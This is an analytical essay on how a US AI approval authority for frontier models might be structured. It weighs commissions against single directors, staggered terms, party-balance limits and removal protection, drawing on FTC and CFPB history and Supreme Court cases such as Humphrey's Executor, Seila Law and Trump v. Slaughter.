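# Commission structure, staggered terms and removal protection for AI regulators

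## How a regulator's leadership can be protected from political control

An AI approval authority is a public body whose permission a developer needs before releasing or substantially changing a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A developer would submit a model with test results, and the authority could approve it, refuse it, approve it on conditions (such as limiting access to vetted customers) or ask for more tests. In a fast-moving market, the delay from further tests can hurt a developer almost as much as a refusal. Any of these decisions can shift a great deal of money between competing firms. Politicians will care about them too, if only because some of those firms are donors and others are critics.

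The law that creates such an authority must also establish who makes its decisions and who can dismiss those people. In the United States, the President normally has the power to dismiss an agency's head. This power mostly works without being used, because a head who knows that a refusal may lead to dismissal will consider that before refusing. But *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (Datla and Revesz, 2013), a survey of the statutes behind 81 federal agencies, calls it a blunt instrument. Firing an official hurts a President politically, so a President does it only when the expected benefit outweighs the harm.

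On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, from at-will removal (dismissal for any reason or none). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the Court upheld such protection the same day for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

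### One head or several

In a single-administrator agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, one person holds all the agency's legal powers. In a multi-member commission, several people share those powers and decide by vote, as the FTC's five members do.

Supporters of commissions usually argue that members have to debate before they decide, and that continuing members can teach new ones. However, a commission acts more slowly than a single head. Datla and Revesz also doubt that commissions are as independent of the President as their structure suggests. In most commissions, the President picks the chair and can demote them at will. The chair typically runs the staff and sets the agenda, and members of the chair's party tend to vote with the chair. In an AI approval authority, a chair with those powers could decide which model came up for a vote, and when.

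Americans call an agency independent when a statute lets the President remove its heads only for a stated cause. Of the 81 agencies in the survey, 23 had such a clause, and 19 of those 23 were commissions. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets, has no such clause, and courts and Presidents long treated its members as if they had one. Datla and Revesz conclude that agencies lie along a spectrum, with each legal feature making them more or less independent of the President.

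### Four protections

Congress has mainly relied on four such features to protect an agency's leadership.

A fixed term gives an official a set number of years in office, which ranged from three to fourteen in the survey. A fixed term alone does not forbid dismissal, but it creates an expectation about how long the official will stay, so a President who cuts it short will be expected to explain why when the Senate considers a successor. A term that outlasts the appointing President's time in office also removes the official's incentive to please that President in order to be reappointed.

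Staggered terms end in different years to stop one President from replacing a whole commission at once. Suppose a hypothetical commission has five members on five-year terms, with one term ending each year. A President who arrives with no allies on it fills one seat in the first year and reaches a majority only in the third. This example assumes that everyone serves a full term, but in practice members often leave early.

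A party-balance rule caps the number of members who may belong to one political party, commonly at three out of five. It guards against a President who fills every vacancy with loyalists. Some evidence suggests that the rule affects how a commission votes. Datla and Revesz cite a study of nine agencies in which Daniel Ho found that a member's party strongly predicted the member's votes, even after accounting for the appointing President's party. However, Presidents are slow to nominate members of the other party, and researchers who studied the federal communications and transport-safety agencies found that seats reserved for that party stayed empty for longer.

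Removal protection is a legal rule that lets a President dismiss an official only for causes such as "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". It is meant to stop a President from firing someone over a policy disagreement or an unwelcome decision in a single case. Its limits were never very clear. When Datla and Revesz wrote, the Supreme Court had not defined those terms, and some scholars thought they would let a President dismiss an official who kept making foolish choices. Presidents mostly avoided dismissals that would have tested those limits.

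The first three protections depend heavily on the fourth. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, points out that a President who can fire commissioners at will can get around a party-balance rule by dismissing everyone from the other party, and can end any term early. At the extreme, the President could fire everyone except the chair. This seems right, but the other protections still have some value, because each firing is public and hurts the President politically, and the President still needs the Senate to fill the seat afterwards.

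If a court rules against removal protection, the doctrine of severability allows it to strike that clause and leave the rest of the statute in force, as the Supreme Court did in its earlier removal cases. An AI approval authority with a removal clause would very probably lose the clause and keep its seats, terms and party limits. It could hardly keep the clause by arguing that it does not exercise executive power, which Article II of the Constitution gives to the President. The Court reads that power as including rulemaking, enforcement and an agency's own adjudication against private parties, and a body that can forbid a company to release a product does at least one of these.

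Congress still has some tools that do not involve dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists two that depend on a commission having several members. One is a quorum, the smallest number of members who must take part for the commission to act. The other is a cross-party vote rule, which sets the voting threshold too high for members of one party to reach alone. Both can severely slow an agency or stop it from acting. If an approval authority deadlocks, the effect depends on whether developers may release a model before the authority decides.

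### Political capture and industry capture

Political capture occurs when elected politicians control a regulator's decisions for their own ends, against the purpose of its statute. A President who presses an AI approval authority to test more strictly for biological risks, where the statute allows it, is setting policy. For an example of capture, suppose the authority's testers find that a new model gives working help with making a pathogen. The developer's founder is a large donor to the President's party. The White House tells the administrator to approve the model before the election or leave, and the administrator approves it.

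Industry capture occurs when the firms a regulator oversees control its decisions, which can happen without any pressure from the White House. For example, an authority with too few engineers might adopt test methods from the largest developer, where two of its five commissioners hope to work when their terms end. Over several years, the tests could shift towards ones that this developer's models pass and its smaller rivals' models fail.

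Removal protection would have helped the administrator in the first story, who could have refused and stayed in office. It would not have helped in the second story and might have made matters worse, because a President who noticed the drift could not have replaced the commissioners responsible without proving neglect or malfeasance. A ban on taking jobs with regulated firms would affect commissioners who hope for such jobs, but it would not protect the administrator.

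Datla and Revesz report that by the 1960s it had become clear that insulated American commissions suffered from capture by interest groups and poor decisions just as ordinary executive agencies did. Reformers proposed more presidential influence as the cure. Long terms help commissioners build expertise and keep their distance from the President, but they also raise the risk that interest groups will win a member over. Rachel Barkow, a law professor whose work Datla and Revesz discuss, recommends other tools against capture, such as independent funding, required qualifications for appointees and duties to consult other agencies.

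William Humphrey's career at the FTC illustrates both political control and possible industry influence. He joined the commission in 1925, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring in *Slaughter*, attributes the appointment mainly to party loyalty and perhaps also to close ties with lumber interests that the FTC had investigated. President Franklin Roosevelt fired him over policy in 1933. Two years later, the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's removal protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a case about a commissioner whose own independence from industry was open to question.

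### Appointment, and who fills in

The Constitution divides senior federal officials into principal and inferior officers. The President nominates principal officers, such as department heads, and the Senate must confirm them. Inferior officers are supervised by more senior officers. Congress may require Senate confirmation for them too, or let the President, a department head or a court appoint them alone. The administrator or commissioners of an AI approval authority would be principal officers, while the head of its testing laboratory would probably be an inferior officer. The Supreme Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of certain inferior officers. The Congressional Research Service considers it an open question whether those restrictions survive *Slaughter*.

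Senate consent can take a long time, leaving offices vacant in the meantime. An acting official temporarily performs the duties of a vacant office without having been confirmed for it, usually with the full authority of the post. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026) describes the main rules, which come from the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998. By default, the first assistant to the office steps in, but the President may instead choose one of certain senior officials of the same agency or anyone the Senate has confirmed for a different job. Acting service has a time limit, which a pending nomination extends. If someone performs the office's exclusive duties in breach of the Act, those actions have no legal force and the agency cannot ratify them later.

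The Federal Vacancies Reform Act makes dismissal much more powerful at an agency with a single administrator. A President who fires the head may be able to install a trusted official from elsewhere in the government as acting head without waiting for the Senate. There is some doubt about whether the Act covers vacancies created by a firing. It applies when an officer "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job, and this broad wording does not exclude dismissals.

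A President has less power to fill vacancies temporarily on a commission than at an agency with a single head. According to *FAQs on the Vacancies Act* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, the Act does not apply to members of multi-member bodies that govern independent establishments or government corporations. An empty seat on such a body stays empty until the Senate confirms someone, unless another law provides for a stand-in or the President makes a temporary appointment during a Senate recess. A President can therefore remove a commissioner more easily than replace one. In March 2025, however, Justice Department lawyers argued that the President has an inherent power to name acting board members at two small foreign-aid foundations. The Congressional Research Service reports that courts that have considered the merits of that claim have so far rejected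 it, though appeals are still under way.

### Expertise against accountability

Supporters of insulation think that some decisions should depend on evidence and law, whoever is in office. Sotomayor's examples include nuclear energy, the money supply and the safety of consumer products. She fears an agency that punishes a President's enemies and does favours for allies, and she adds that firms plan their business expecting even-handed treatment. An approval authority would be prone to both kinds of abuse, since delaying one developer's model by a few weeks helps its competitor.

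Supporters of presidential control answer that somebody has to be responsible to voters, who can vote out a President but not a commissioner. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority in *Slaughter*, argues that this works only if the President can dismiss the commissioner. He also doubts that officials insulated from the President answer only to the public, since they often defer more to Congress. Research on commissions gives this some support, and Datla and Revesz cite it as evidence that commissions respond more to Congress than to the President.

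Devins and Lewis (2023), who surveyed senior officials in executive-branch and independent agencies in 2014 and 2020, think Republicans are wrong to treat independent agencies as the enemy of presidential control and Democrats are wrong to defend the agencies' expertise reflexively. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) welcomes presidential oversight of the commissions' rules but calls the wider consequences of *Slaughter* "mixed and potentially troubling".

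For AI approvals, the case for protecting the regulator from political control depends largely on the kind of question it has to answer. Testers can roughly measure whether a model helps a novice build a weapon, and a President has little to add to the result. How much of that risk to accept in exchange for the model's benefits is a choice about values, and the argument for letting an elected official make it is far stronger. A single approval decision usually involves both kinds of question.

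## The Federal Trade Commission: five seats, staggered terms and a limit on party members

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to replace the Bureau of Corporations, an investigating office inside the Department of Commerce. The Senate committee that handled the bill wanted commissioners who would stay long enough to understand industry, and it staggered their terms so that the whole membership could not change at once. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, calls the result a compromise in which commissioners would use their own judgement, but the President would choose them, Congress would oversee them and courts could review their actions.

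### The rules

The governing section of the U.S. Code, *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal*, keeps most of the 1914 wording. The President nominates five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. Each term lasts seven years, and no more than three commissioners may belong to the same party. Someone who takes over a seat partway through a term serves only the rest of it, so the terms keep expiring in their original order. When seats are empty, the remaining commissioners can still use all of the FTC's powers.

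The statute does not require commissioners to have any background in antitrust or consumer protection law, as Braden (2026) points out in *Quo Vadis—Federal Trade Commission?*, a critical history by a retired judge who once worked for the FTC's chairman.

Three later changes affected who controls the commission. In 1938 Congress let commissioners stay on after their terms end until a successor takes office.

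The second change came in 1950, when President Harry Truman's reorganisation plan let the President choose the chair and gave the chair control over staff, the distribution of work and spending. Until then the commissioners had chosen their own chair, and they usually passed the job to a different member each year. A chart from the FTC (2018) lists 36 chairmanships between 1915 and 1950. The full commission still sets general policy, approves the chair's picks to head major units and divides the budget between major programmes.

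In 1961, a plan from President John F. Kennedy let the commission delegate decisions to individual members or staff. To preserve the commission's bipartisan character, the plan also let "a majority of the Commission less one member" require the full commission to review a delegated decision. On a full commission that takes two votes, the number the smaller party has when the split is 3–2. An AI approval authority could use a similar rule. Staff might approve minor updates to a model, and two commissioners who thought an update was more than minor could bring it before all five.

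### Humphrey's Executor

In July 1933 Roosevelt asked William Humphrey to resign from the FTC so that he could choose his own people, and said this was no reflection on Humphrey or his work. In August he wrote again that their minds did not "go along together" on the commission's policies. According to Braden, Humphrey had vowed to approve no FTC action unless it aimed to "help business help itself". Humphrey's term ran until September 1938, and he refused to leave. On 7 October Roosevelt removed him in a single sentence that gave no reason. Humphrey insisted until his death the following February that he was still a commissioner, and his executor sued for about four months' pay.

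In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court first considered whether the FTC Act limited the President's power to remove commissioners. The government argued that the Act's list of three grounds for removal did not exclude others. It relied on a 1903 case in which the President had dismissed a customs appraiser, even though the statute for that post listed the same three grounds. The Court replied that the appraiser had no fixed term, so a limit on removal would have let him keep the job for life, whereas FTC commissioners served seven-year terms. The Court concluded that a fixed term together with listed causes was enough to show that Congress meant to protect commissioners for the length of their terms.

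The harder question was whether the Constitution allowed this. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had held that the President could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and had written broadly about the President's power over executive officers in general. The justices now confined *Myers* to "purely executive officers". They reasoned that a postmaster only carries out the law, whereas the FTC's duties were mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", meaning they resembled the work of a legislature or a court. The commission investigated industries and reported to Congress, advised courts on the wording of antitrust decrees, and heard complaints of unfair competition, which it could order a company to stop. The justices concluded that if Congress could require a body to do such work independently of the President, it could also forbid the President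 to fire the members at will, since that power might undermine their independence. The decision was unanimous, but it left open whether Congress could protect officials who resembled neither postmasters nor FTC commissioners.

The reasoning had an obvious weakness, because the FTC itself issued the complaints it then heard, and charging companies with breaking the law looks a lot like executing the law. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1952 that "'quasi' is a smooth cover which we draw over our confusion". By 1988 the Court accepted that even the FTC's 1935 powers would count as executive, at least to some degree. In *Slaughter*, the Court counts only one later case that applied the 1935 ruling, a 1958 decision about a body that handled wartime compensation claims. But the Court did not overrule the 1935 ruling for 91 years, and Congress kept designing agencies as if it were sound.

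### The commissions that followed

Roosevelt tried to undo the result by statute. A committee he appointed called the independent agencies a "headless fourth branch" and proposed putting them under cabinet officers. Congress refused in 1938, partly because the dictatorships in Europe had made it wary of a stronger presidency.

Devins and Lewis (2023), in *The Independent Agency Myth*, define independent agencies as multi-member bodies outside the executive departments whose members serve fixed terms. They count 30 in 1935 and 59 in 2021. The number of other agencies grew faster, so the independent share of all agencies fell from about 24% to 14%.

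The need for expertise does not explain very well which agencies became commissions. Environmental protection and food and drug safety are arguably as complex as railway regulation, yet both ended up with agencies under ordinary presidential control. *Not-So-Independent Agencies* (Devins and Lewis, 2008) argues that Congress mostly creates commissions when it distrusts the President. In 1971 Richard Nixon proposed a consumer safety agency inside a cabinet department. Democrats in Congress worried about his ties to business and instead created the Consumer Product Safety Commission, with staggered seven-year terms. Congress had also been considering an independent agency for the environment, but Nixon acted first and set up the Environmental Protection Agency through a reorganisation plan in 1970.

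Presidents sometimes accept a commission because they get to choose its first members. A President who signed a law creating an AI approval authority modeled on the FTC would fill all five seats, and because the terms are staggered, some of those appointees would still be serving under the next President. This makes the first appointments unusually valuable, and it gives a Congress that distrusts the current President a reason to wait before creating the authority.

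### How many seats a President can fill

The first five FTC commissioners had terms of three, four, five, six and seven years, which expired in successive Septembers from 1917 to 1921. Their successors got seven years each, so the next terms expired from 1924 to 1928. The pattern has repeated ever since, with one term expiring in each of five consecutive Septembers and none in the next two.

A presidential term covers four Septembers. Two, three or four commissioners' terms expire in that time, depending on where it falls in the seven-year cycle. George W. Bush and Barack Obama each had four expire in their first terms and two in their second. Three expired in Donald Trump's first term and three in Joe Biden's. In the presidential term that began in January 2025, two expire, in 2025 and 2026, and the next expires in 2029.

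If a commission has N seats and evenly spaced terms of T years, an average of 4N/T terms end during a four-year presidency. For the FTC, with five seats and seven-year terms, this is 20/7, or about 2.9. The table compares the FTC with two other designs, and its last column shows how long it takes for enough terms to end that a new President can appoint a majority.

| Design | Expiries in one presidential term | Seats needed for a majority | Wait for that many expiries |
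|---|---|---|---|
| FTC: five seats, seven-year terms | 2 to 4 | 3 | 2 years 8 months to 4 years 8 months |
| Five seats, five-year terms, one ending each year | 4 | 3 | 2 to 3 years |
| Seven seats, fourteen-year terms, one ending every two years | 2 | 4 | 6 to 8 years |

With five-year terms, every President who serves a full term can appoint a majority. At the FTC, some Presidents cannot do so just by waiting for terms to expire. Congress gave the Federal Reserve's board seven seats with fourteen-year terms, so even a two-term President who waits for expiries cannot appoint a majority until the last years in office. That much insulation has a drawback for a regulator of fast-moving technology. Someone who joined an AI approval authority in 2026 on a fourteen-year term would still be there in 2040, judging models that nobody can describe today.

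In practice the wait can be shorter, because FTC commissioners have often left early. The FTC chart shows that all five original commissioners had left by the end of May 1918, when only one of their five terms had expired.

Something similar happened a century later. One commissioner left in 2015, another in 2016 and a third in early 2017, and for more than a year nobody replaced them. The FTC ran with one Republican and one Democrat until the Democrat left in late April 2018. Four new commissioners took office in the first two days of May. Trump had been President for less than sixteen months, and only one FTC term had expired in that time, but his appointees now held four of the five seats. The vacancies had largely undone the effect of staggering the terms. If Congress wants staggered terms to slow a President's appointment of a majority, it also has to consider how quickly seats are filled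 under the previous President.

### How one vacancy can turn a majority

A President can sometimes gain a friendly majority with one appointment. Suppose that Democrats hold three seats and Republicans two when a Republican President takes office. If one Democrat leaves, the commission is split 2–2, and the President can appoint a third Republican to create a 3–2 Republican majority. If a Republican leaves instead, the President can appoint a more loyal Republican, but the Democrats keep their majority.

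The FTC had this make-up in January 2025. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Slaughter*, Trump named a new chair on his first day in office. Lina Khan, the Democrat who had chaired the commission under Biden, resigned her seat a few weeks later, as outgoing chairs customarily do. This left two members of each party. Trump could then have gained a Republican majority without dismissing anyone, by filling the vacant seat with the Senate's consent. In March, he fired the two remaining Democrats.

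No statute required Khan to resign. If she had stayed, the Democrats would have kept their majority until the Senate confirmed a Republican for one of their expired seats. The custom of chairs resigning therefore helps a new President a good deal, and party control of a commission would change more slowly if its chairs did not follow it.

The holdover rule of 1938 can also delay a change of majority. Edith Ramirez's term ended in September 2015, but she remained a commissioner until early 2017. The rule keeps seats filled so that the agency can work, but it also lets the Senate prolong an old majority by refusing to vote on a nominee. An AI approval authority could limit holdovers to a set period, such as six months, but its seats would then be more likely to go empty.

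No party may hold more than three of the five seats, but the other two are not reserved for the main opposition. Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, started the commission in 1915 with three Democrats, two members of the short-lived Progressive Party and no Republicans. Independents do not count towards any party's limit. Elizabeth Hanford Dole, whom the chart lists as an independent, sat on the commission from 1973 to 1979 and later became a Republican senator. The seats are not assigned to particular parties either. When the commission filled up in May 2018, Republicans took over two seats from Democrats, and a Democrat took over one from a Republican.

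### How soon Presidents gain control in practice

The best numbers on this come from the 2008 article, in which Devins and Lewis tracked the membership of twelve regulatory commissions, including the FTC, from Warren Harding's presidency to George W. Bush's. For each President's first term, they measured how long it took for members of the President's party to form a majority, and for the President's own appointees to do so.

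Presidents had a party majority after nine or ten months on average. Those who succeeded a President of their own party needed one or two months, because they usually inherited a majority, while those who took over from the other party needed 13 to 14. Presidents took 26 months on average to appoint a majority of the members themselves. If FTC commissioners left only when their terms expired, a President would need at least 32 months to appoint a majority. The difference suggests that early departures shorten the wait, but the comparison is rough because the twelve commissions had different terms.

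Devins and Lewis had expected Presidents to gain control faster, because they assumed that many members would leave when the White House changed hands. There were more vacancies after a change of party, about nine across the twelve commissions compared with four or five otherwise, but most of the extra vacancies were in seats that the new President's own party had held. Outgoing Presidents tend to give their own partisans the longest remaining terms, so the first terms to expire belong disproportionately to the new President's party. Commissioners from the losing party also served more of their terms. After a change of party, they left about four and a half months early on average, while members of the new President's party left eleven months early.

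Presidents have been waiting longer for party majorities. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush needed an average of twenty months to get them, largely because the Senate took longer to confirm nominees. If an AI approval authority had a delay that long, developers might bring several generations of models before a commission whose majority opposed the President, and a President elected on a promise to change AI policy could spend almost half a term without the votes to do it.

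### Whether the party limit produces real opponents

A President could get around the party limit by choosing members of the other party who privately agree with the White House. Devins and Lewis found that this was no longer common, though they had suspected it was. Opposition senators now use holds (a way for one senator to delay a nomination) and other tactics to make sure the President nominates people loyal to their party. The Senate also increasingly considers Republican and Democratic nominees together, so each party has something to lose if it blocks the other's choice. Daniel Ho, who studied party-balance rules, also found that commissioners from the opposition party are particularly loyal to it.

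According to Devins and Lewis, a commissioner's party became a better predictor of their votes from about 1980, when Ronald Reagan began to screen nominees for ideology more carefully and the two parties in Congress moved further apart.

Polarisation delays a President's majority on a commission, because the other party's members stay in their seats and its senators obstruct appointments. But once the majority exists, its members are more likely to agree with the President than they would have been in 1960. Devins and Lewis conclude that Presidents with a party majority have more influence over these agencies than ever before.

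This seems right, but the study only counts seats and infers influence from party loyalty. Evidence about decisions is older. Devins and Lewis cite 1982 work by the political scientist Terry Moe that found a "gradual, partisan-directed presidential impact" on the decisions of independent agencies between 1947 and 1977. So even in the less polarised period, when the removal clause was intact, commissions' decisions gradually moved towards the President's party.

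On a commission of five, two members who genuinely oppose the majority can dissent in public, and at the FTC they can call up delegated decisions for review. They cannot stop three members who vote together. A rule requiring votes from both parties would give the two a veto, as at the Federal Election Commission, but could also cause deadlock.

### What officials say about their own agencies

The 2023 article addresses the question with two surveys of senior officials that Devins and Lewis conducted, one under Obama in 2014 and one under Trump in 2020. The first had 3,551 respondents, a participation rate of 24%. The second, conducted during the pandemic, had 1,779 respondents, a rate of 11%.

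Officials rated how much influence various groups had over policy at their agency, from 0 (none) to 4 (a great deal). Officials at executive agencies rated the White House 2.93 on average in 2014 and 3.05 in 2020, while those at independent agencies rated it 1.82 and 2.19. On the face of it, this is good evidence that the commission structure works.

Devins and Lewis interpret it differently. They note that political appointees were just as influential at independent agencies as at executive ones, with averages a little above 3, and especially influential at the major commissions. In their view, the White House still gets what it wants through the people it appoints, but with a delay. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same finding. The reviewer argues that if Presidents control an agency mainly by choosing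 its leaders, they have less control when they cannot easily fire or threaten those leaders.

I think the reviewer has the stronger argument about what happens between appointments. A commissioner who agrees with the President on most things may still balk at approving a particular AI model for a donor, and the power to dismiss matters most in that situation. But the surveys cannot show how much of the gap in White House influence came from removal protection and how much from fixed terms, party limits or the habit of leaving commissions alone. Both surveys also predate *Slaughter*, so the gap may have narrowed since.

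The same data bear on Roberts's claim that officials insulated from the President often defer more to Congress. Officials at independent agencies rated congressional committees as more influential than the White House. However, they rated those committees at only 2.43 in 2014 and 2.66 in 2020, slightly lower than officials at executive agencies did (2.63 and 2.89). Congress seems to matter more at commissions mainly relative to the White House, which has less influence there. These ratings are perceptions and the differences are small, but they give little support to the idea that commissions simply answer to Congress instead of the President.

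The surveys do not show that commissions have more skilled staff than executive agencies. Officials rated the skills of staff at other agencies they dealt with. Independent agencies scored lower than executive agencies on average in 2014, and in 2020 there was no statistically significant difference. Ratings varied widely among independent agencies in 2014, when the FTC, the Federal Reserve and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were among the best rated and many small boards did badly. Devins and Lewis suggest that recruits may care more about other features of a job than about the agency's structure. Skilled lawyers, for instance, may go where they can argue cases in federal court. An AI approval authority would probably attract good engineers more through pay and access to frontier models than through staggered terms for its commissioners.

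The structure also did little to keep agendas stable on contested subjects. In 2020, officials at the major commissions reported almost as much change in their agency's agenda after Trump took over from Obama as officials at executive agencies did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Change was greatest where the parties disagreed most, as at the communications and equal employment commissions. It was small at technical bodies, including both commissions like the National Transportation Safety Board and executive agencies like the Bureau of Labor Statistics. An authority that decided which AI models people may use would probably be contested too, even if much of its daily work was technical.

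Devins and Lewis recommend that Congress stop using the independent commission for new programmes but keep it for the major existing ones. One reason they give is that the White House neglects independent agencies. Officials at these agencies reported that it made very little effort to give them what they needed, and small commissions in particular often struggle to get their seats filled. This concern is weaker for AI approvals, which a White House is unlikely to neglect. Their doubts about expertise and stability apply more strongly.

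*The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies* (Devins 2026) argues that political give-and-take matters more than the statutory design of agencies or the Supreme Court's removal doctrine. Devins puts much of the responsibility on Congress for going along with presidential control and failing to defend its own powers. If Devins is right, an AI approval authority would need continuing support in Congress as well as a well-drafted statute. Drafting would still matter, because rules on quorums, holdovers and delegated decisions determine what Congress has to do to protect an agency.

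### Industry influence

There is little direct evidence on whether commissions are better than single heads at resisting the firms they regulate. The influence scores above cover the White House, Congress and political appointees, but not industry. A fair comparison is also hard to find, because no one can observe how the FTC would have acted under a single administrator, and agencies that differ in structure usually regulate different industries too.

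Five commissioners should, in principle, be harder for a developer to sway than a single administrator. The developer has to persuade three of them to get an approval, and a dissenting commissioner can tell the public what went wrong. But if four commissioners are evenly divided, the developer needs to persuade only the fifth.

The evidence on the FTC's own record is mostly anecdotal and unflattering. Braden recounts that the early commission considered proposed rules at "trade practice conferences" initiated by companies, and that its seats went to political has-beens. She also quotes Richard Posner, later a prominent federal judge, who in 1969 described the commission as "rudderless", "obsessed with trivia" and "politicized". Braden wants to move the FTC into the Justice Department, so her selection is hardly neutral. Most of these complaints also concern poor management more than capture,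 and single-headed agencies have drawn many similar ones.

Two episodes from this history suggest why there may be no general answer. In 1933, removal protection favoured a business-friendly commissioner over a President who wanted to regulate more aggressively. Four decades later, Congress made a commission responsible for consumer safety because it feared that business would influence the regulator through the President. Insulation from the White House helps limit industry influence when industry's allies are in the White House, but helps preserve it when they are already on the commission.

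## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: one director with a fixed term

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, after the financial crisis, to regulate mortgages, credit cards and other consumer financial products. It gave the CFPB a single head, as at the Environmental Protection Agency, with the same removal protection as an FTC commissioner. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down that protection and left the rest of the design in place. The CFPB's history since then is good evidence of how much a fixed term matters when the President can fire the director.

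### The design of 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled US financial regulation, gave all the bureau's powers to one director, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. *Supreme Court holds that CFPB's structure is unconstitutional*, a memo by Paul, Weiss, the law firm that won the case, notes that Congress labelled the agency an "independent bureau". The director had a five-year term, which the President could end early only on the same three grounds as at the FTC.

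The bureau also doesn't depend on annual appropriations from Congress, as most agencies do. The CFPB's director decides how much the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount from its earnings, up to a cap. Congress originally set the cap at 12% of the Fed's operating expenses. Supporters of this arrangement wanted to stop banks from retaliating against the regulator by lobbying Congress to cut its budget.

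Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed the agency as a commission in 2007, and the Obama administration's 2009 plan gave it a board. Congress switched to a single director while working on the final law. Defenders of the change argued that one director could act quickly, could not deadlock and would have to answer personally for the results. They also had a precedent in the Comptroller of the Currency, who has supervised national banks alone since the Civil War. A commission with a party-balance rule would probably also have given two of its five seats to a party that had mostly voted against creating the agency.

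Having a single director soon proved a disadvantage, because senators could hold up much of the bureau's work by blocking one nominee. Blocking a nominee to a commission usually leaves only one seat empty. In 2011, 44 Republican senators announced that they would oppose any nominee until Congress replaced the director with a board and put the bureau's budget under yearly appropriations. Without a director, the bureau could not use its new powers over nonbank lenders. Obama installed Richard Cordray through a recess appointment in January 2012, and the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013.

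### Seila Law v. CFPB

In 2017 the CFPB demanded documents from Seila Law, a California firm that helped people with their debts, because it suspected the firm of breaking telemarketing rules. The firm refused and argued that the bureau's structure was unconstitutional. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the CFPB's director, a Trump appointee, agreed with the firm that the removal clause was invalid, so the Court asked an outside lawyer to defend the clause.

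The Court ruled for the firm by five votes to four on 29 June 2020, six years before *Slaughter*. Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the general rule that the President may remove executive officers at will. He found two exceptions in the Court's earlier cases.

One exception to the president's removal power came from *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 ruling on the FTC. According to Courthouse News, Roberts limited it to "multimember expert agencies that do not wield substantial executive power". The CFPB had a single director with a great deal of executive power, who could write binding rules under 19 federal statutes, decide cases inside the agency and sue companies for very large penalties.

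The other exception covered inferior officers with limited duties and no power to make policy. In 1988 the Court had upheld removal protection on this basis for an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated particular officials. But the CFPB's director was a principal officer who made policy for a large part of the economy.

Neither exception fitted, and the majority declined to add a third. Roberts found only four earlier examples of a single head with removal protection. One was the Comptroller, who had it for about a year during the Civil War, and the other three dated from 1978 or later. He also argued that the Constitution divides power almost everywhere except in the presidency, where power can be concentrated because the President faces elections.

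Roberts thought the length of the term made the problem worse, because a President might never get to appoint a director. If a director starts less than a year before a President takes office, the director's five-year term will outlast a four-year presidency. A President could therefore win an election on a promise to change consumer protection and spend all four years with a director who opposed the change. At the FTC, at least two commissioners' terms expire during every full presidential term.

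Roberts concluded that the CFPB's funding further weakened presidential control. A President normally has some influence over an agency through the budget, by proposing spending and by signing or vetoing the bills, but the CFPB's money bypassed that process. For an AI approval authority, adding a second protection such as independent funding can therefore make removal protection harder to defend in court.

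Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting for four justices, saw no basis for the general rule or for distinguishing commissions from single heads. *Supreme Court Concludes That Dodd Franks For Cause CFPB Director Removal Provision*, a summary by another law firm, Shearman, quotes her as writing that the majority's exceptions were "made up for the occasion". In her view, the Constitution lets Congress decide how much independence an agency needs. She also argued that a President has at least as much control over one director as over a commission, since it is easier to supervise one person and to know whom to blame.

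Kagan's point about supervision is persuasive, but Roberts has the stronger argument about appointments, because staggered terms guarantee each President some choice of members and a single five-year term does not. Congress could have guaranteed each President a choice of director by setting a four-year term that ended soon after each inauguration, but this would have given up most of the insulation the term was meant to provide.

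### Striking the clause and keeping the agency

The Court then had to decide what to do with an agency whose removal clause was invalid. Roberts pointed out that under Dodd-Frank, the rest of the Act stands if a court strikes down part of it. As SCOTUSblog reported, he found nothing to suggest that Congress "would have preferred no CFPB to a CFPB supervised by the President". Jim Hamilton's securities law blog (2020) quotes Roberts's preference for "a scalpel rather than a bulldozer".

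The four dissenters supported this remedy, which gave it seven votes. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch had voted against the removal clause but did not support the remedy. Thomas thought the Court could settle the case by refusing to enforce the demand for documents, without deciding what should happen to the clause.

The ruling left the CFPB with all its powers, its separate funding and a director whom the President could fire. Many members of Congress had voted for the powers on the understanding that the director would be independent. Roberts noted that Congress could still turn the bureau into a multi-member agency, but Congress did not, so the court's remedy became the permanent design. That option became much less valuable once *Slaughter* ended removal protection at the FTC. Drafters of an AI approval authority should therefore ask whether they would still give it the same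 powers without the removal clause.

### Collins v. Yellen and past decisions

A year later, in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court applied the rule to the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which also had one director with a five-year term and removal protection. The FHFA oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. Its defenders argued that it was less powerful than the CFPB because it regulated a handful of companies and seldom dealt with the public. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the President's removal power does not depend on how important an agency is. An AI approval authority therefore could not have kept its administrator's removal protection by arguing that it regulated only four or five developers.

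The shareholders of the two companies also wanted to undo a deal that sent nearly all of the companies' profits to the Treasury. They argued that a director unlawfully protected from removal had no authority to carry it out. The Court disagreed, reasoning that the President had appointed the directors and the Senate had confirmed them, so they held office lawfully, and the invalid limit on removing them did not make their actions void.

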